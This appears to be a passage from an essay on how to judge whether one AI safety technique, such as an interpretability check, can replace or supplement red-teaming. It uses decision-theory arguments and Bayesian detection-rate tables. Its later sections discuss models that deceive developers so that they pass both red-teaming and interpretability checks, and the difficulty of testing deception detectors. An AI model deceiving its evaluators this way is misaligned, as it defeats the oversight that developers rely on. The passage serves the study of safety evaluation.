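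Repeated choices under the weaker standard can leave someone worse off. A developer might replace a month of red-teaming with an interpretability check, then replace the check with three weeks of red-teaming. If the board can't rank the check against either amount of red-teaming, neither replacement looks like a loss, but the developer ends up with a week less red-teaming than it started with. Small margins allow a similar creep, but this one can happen without any margin. The philosopher John Broome has suggested a remedy for the same problem with careers. Someone who chooses law over music has thereby also rejected any worse career in music. By the same reasoning, a developer should compare each replacement with every technique it has given up, not just the current one.

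### Requiring no loss on any dimension

A developer doesn't need an exchange rate between harms if the new technique is at least as good on every dimension of safety, because it is then at least as good overall. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, defend a closely related rule called Strong Pareto, which holds that an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others.

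The rule fails if we weaken "at least as good" to "not worse". Hedden and Muñoz show this with an example about three people's welfare, and the example works equally well with three hazards. Suppose nobody can rank results of type x, or of the slightly better type x+, against results of type y.

| Hazard | Technique A | Technique B | Technique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | y | x+ | x |
| Weapons | x | y | x+ |
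| Fraud | x+ | x | y |

A is better than B on fraud. Nobody can rank their results on the other two hazards, so A isn't worse there, and under the weakened rule A is better overall. By the same reasoning, B is better than C because of its results on cyberattacks, and C is better than A because of its results on weapons. The three techniques can't each be better than the next in a circle, so the weakened rule must be wrong. A developer therefore can't count a new technique as passing on a hazard where it can't be compared with the standard one.

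Margins can also hide an overall loss. Suppose a new technique is worse than the standard one on each of five hazards, but always by less than the margin. It can pass all five non-inferiority tests even though being worse on every hazard makes it worse overall. Hedden and Muñoz argue that even tiny differences count in such comparisons. A developer who uses this reply should report the estimated loss on each hazard as well as the five passes.

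The list of dimensions also has to be complete. Chang objected to Pareto rules on the grounds that extra pleasure could make a life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz answer that balance would then be a separate dimension. For a safety technique, the list should also include overlap with other safeguards, because a filter that does well alone may miss the same attacks as the next safeguard.

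Few replacements are likely to meet this standard. If Gemma were the reference, Borealis would fail to meet it at most sizes because of the Language category. The more finely a developer divides the hazards, the more likely it is to find a loss in at least one of them.

### Comparing expected harm

Another way to combine the dimensions is to estimate how much harm would remain under each technique. The developer multiplies the probability of each kind of harm by its severity and adds up the results. Each technique then has a single number, so either one is better or the two are equal.

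The difficulty is finding the probabilities. Suppose a new technique would prevent 1,000 more frauds a year than the standard one, each costing $1,000, but would slightly raise the chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. Preventing the frauds saves $1 million a year. If the yearly chance of the disaster rises by 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is also $1 million, and the two techniques are equally good. If it rises by 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is ten times the savings, and if it rises by 1 in a million, it is a tenth of the savings. A developer could not determine which of these increases is right with a test of any realistic size.

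This reply therefore replaces the philosophical problem with a practical one. The reply still helps if the new technique is better at every plausible probability, because the developer then doesn't need the exact figure. In the example, the developer would only need to show that the chance of a disaster rises by less than 1 in 100,000.

Some people would also refuse to put a price on some harms. Raz gives the example of someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, part of being capable of companionship is believing that it is incommensurable with money. Someone might feel the same way about users' privacy. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. If a company wants to replace a safeguard, affected people who hold this kind of view may reject its whole calculation, however accurate the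 figures are.

### Fixing the weights for one decision

A hospital or a local authority could set an exchange rate for its own decision, even if not everybody accepts it, by deciding in advance how much each category of failure matters to the people it serves. It could also rank two options without any exchange rate by setting an order of priority, for example by comparing critical failures first and using average scores only to break ties.

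Rough weights can be enough to rank two models, as the Simula results show. Among the largest models, Borealis's rate of critical failures was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's in the Language category but 7.5 points lower overall. If Language made up a quarter of the scenarios, Borealis's rate would be about 11 points lower on the rest, and Gemma would have the lower weighted rate only if Language received more than about three-quarters of the total weight. An authority that thinks Language matters less than everything else put together could therefore rank Borealis ahead on critical failures without settling on exact weights. Reporting the weight at which the ranking changes is often more useful than defending one set of weights.

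As with a margin, someone other than the developer should set the weights, and should do so before seeing the results. The verdict applies only to that decision, and a bank with different priorities might reasonably reach the opposite verdict.

Weights can't fix a poor measurement either. Gringras's estimate of how reliable a combined safety score would be was too imprecise to support using one. Gautam and colleagues showed that their scores could separate ordinary models from copies modified to stop refusing requests, so the scale responds to a large difference in safety. But when a very strong model questioned the candidates, all the ordinary models scored so low that the differences between them largely disappeared. They also warn that a higher score doesn't make a model safe to use. The largest Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100 on average and passed 21.7 percent of the time.

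### Comparing what a clean result is worth

Unlike filters and training methods, techniques that produce evidence, such as red-teaming and interpretability checks, are supposed to change how confident we are that a model is sound. We can therefore compare them by how likely a model is to be faulty after passing each one.

Let p be the chance that the model is faulty before the test, m the share of faulty models that the technique misses, and f the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is faulty after a clean result is:

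p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

Suppose p, the share of models that are faulty, is 10 percent. Red-teaming catches 80 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. The interpretability check catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 100 of them faulty.

| Tests passed | Faulty models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passing model is faulty |
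|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Red-teaming | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Interpretability check | 40 | 891 | 4.3% |
| Both, if they err independently | 8 | 846 | 0.9% |
| Both, if the check catches only faults that red-teaming catches too | 20 | 846 | 2.3% |

Replacing red-teaming with the check would nearly double the chance that an approved model is faulty, from 2.3 to 4.3 percent. To give equally strong evidence, the check would have to catch about 79 percent of faulty models if its false alarm rate stayed at 1 percent. The ranking doesn't depend on the starting figure of 10 percent, because changing that figure moves both results in the same direction.

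The order reverses when a technique flags a model as faulty. A model that red-teaming flags has a 64 percent chance of being faulty, while one that the check flags has an 87 percent chance, because the check raises so few false alarms. *Diagnosing ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAP) in UK NHS ICUs*, a study of a new medical test, explains that doctors need high sensitivity to rule a disease out and high specificity to rule it in. Likewise, red-teaming is better for deciding that a model is sound, and the check is better for confirming that it is faulty. The sceptic is right that neither technique is better at everything, but a developer deciding whether to release a model after a clean result can compare them on how well they rule out faults.

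### A poor replacement can be a good addition

Medical researchers plan for this possibility before they evaluate a test. According to *Comparative accuracy*, an article in the *BMJ*, a new test can replace an existing one, come before it as triage, or supplement it as an add-on. In *Targeted test evaluation*, triage determines which patients get the existing test, while an add-on comes afterwards to make the overall diagnosis more accurate. The interpretability check in the example is a poor replacement for red-teaming, but it may be a good addition.

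The red team missed 20 of the 100 faulty models, and the value of adding the new check depends on how many of those 20 it would catch. The check catches 60 of the 100 overall. If the two techniques err independently, those 60 include 12 of the 20, but they could also include all 20 or none, so the developer should test the check on faulty models that have already passed red-teaming. A check that caught only those 20 would be a terrible replacement for red-teaming, because it would miss the other 80, but the two together would catch all 100.

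Adding a test can also increase one kind of error, depending on how the results are combined. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, which gives advice on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, recommends that researchers state how they combine results. If the two techniques err independently and the developer holds back a model when either one flags it, the developer will wrongly hold back about 54 of the 900 sound models, compared with 45 under red-teaming alone. If the developer holds back a model only when both flag it, almost no sound models will be held back, but 52 of the 100 faulty ones will get through. When two tests give strongly correlated results, the paper suggests that researchers discuss dropping one.

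### Whether techniques fail together

The value of adding a technique therefore depends on which failures it shares with those already in use, and researchers don't know much about these shared failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* judges training on human feedback vulnerable to five of seven general conditions for failure, and applies the same list to other methods.

One of those methods is representation engineering, an interpretability-based technique that finds patterns in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. According to the paper, it is vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions: when a model learns to deceive early in its development, and when a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways. Human feedback is also vulnerable to both. Representation engineering could therefore cover three of human feedback's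 five weaknesses, but not the two that are probably hardest to notice.

The paper finds that debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, is a more promising partner for representation engineering. Debate has more weaknesses than representation engineering, but early deception isn't one of them. The only weakness the two clearly share is dangerous generalisation.

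These theoretical judgements don't show how likely each condition is, and the paper leaves out safety evaluations, so it doesn't establish whether red teams and interpretability checks miss the same faults. It does suggest that they might, because a model that deceives its developers could both behave well in front of a red team and mislead an interpretability tool.

Even a few such models would weaken the combination. Suppose 10 of the 100 faulty models in the example are good enough at deception to pass both tests, and the techniques err independently on the other 90. If each technique's overall rates stay the same, about 13 faulty models pass both tests instead of 8, and the chance that a passing model is faulty rises from 0.9 to about 1.6 percent.

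### Rates for faults that nobody planted

A sceptic can reasonably object that researchers know a technique's detection rate only for faults they planted themselves. The rate may be quite different for faults that arise naturally, which would undermine these calculations.

Deception detectors are hard to evaluate because testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Many apparent examples have simpler explanations. For instance, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, but it is probably reacting to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.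 A model that lies in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part. A misleading prompt can also change what a model treats as true, in which case its false statement may be sincere.

Deliberately training a fault into a model doesn't remove these difficulties. Smith and colleagues consider these "model organisms" promising, but say that establishing what one believes and wants is about as hard as it is for an ordinary model. A detector that works on simple planted deception might also work on strategic deception, but researchers would need real examples of strategic deception to check.

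Different rates could reverse the verdict. Suppose red-teaming catches 80 percent of planted faults but only 30 percent of natural ones, while the interpretability check catches 60 percent of both. A clean result would then leave a 7.6 percent chance that the model is faulty if it came from red-teaming, and a 4.3 percent chance if it came from the check. If instead red-teaming catches 80 percent of natural faults and the check catches only 10 percent, a clean result from the check would leave a 9.2 percent chance, hardly better than no test. Experiments on planted faults can't show which scenario is closer to the truth.

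This is a strong objection to replacing red-teaming, but it applies to red-teaming too. A developer who doesn't know how often red-teaming catches natural faults can't show that keeping it is safer than switching. The objection is much weaker against using both techniques, because the case for that doesn't depend on knowing accurately how often either one catches faults. If an alarm from either technique is enough to hold a model back, adding the new check can't let through a faulty model that red-teaming would have stopped, as long as the developer doesn't cut back on red-teaming to free up resources for it.
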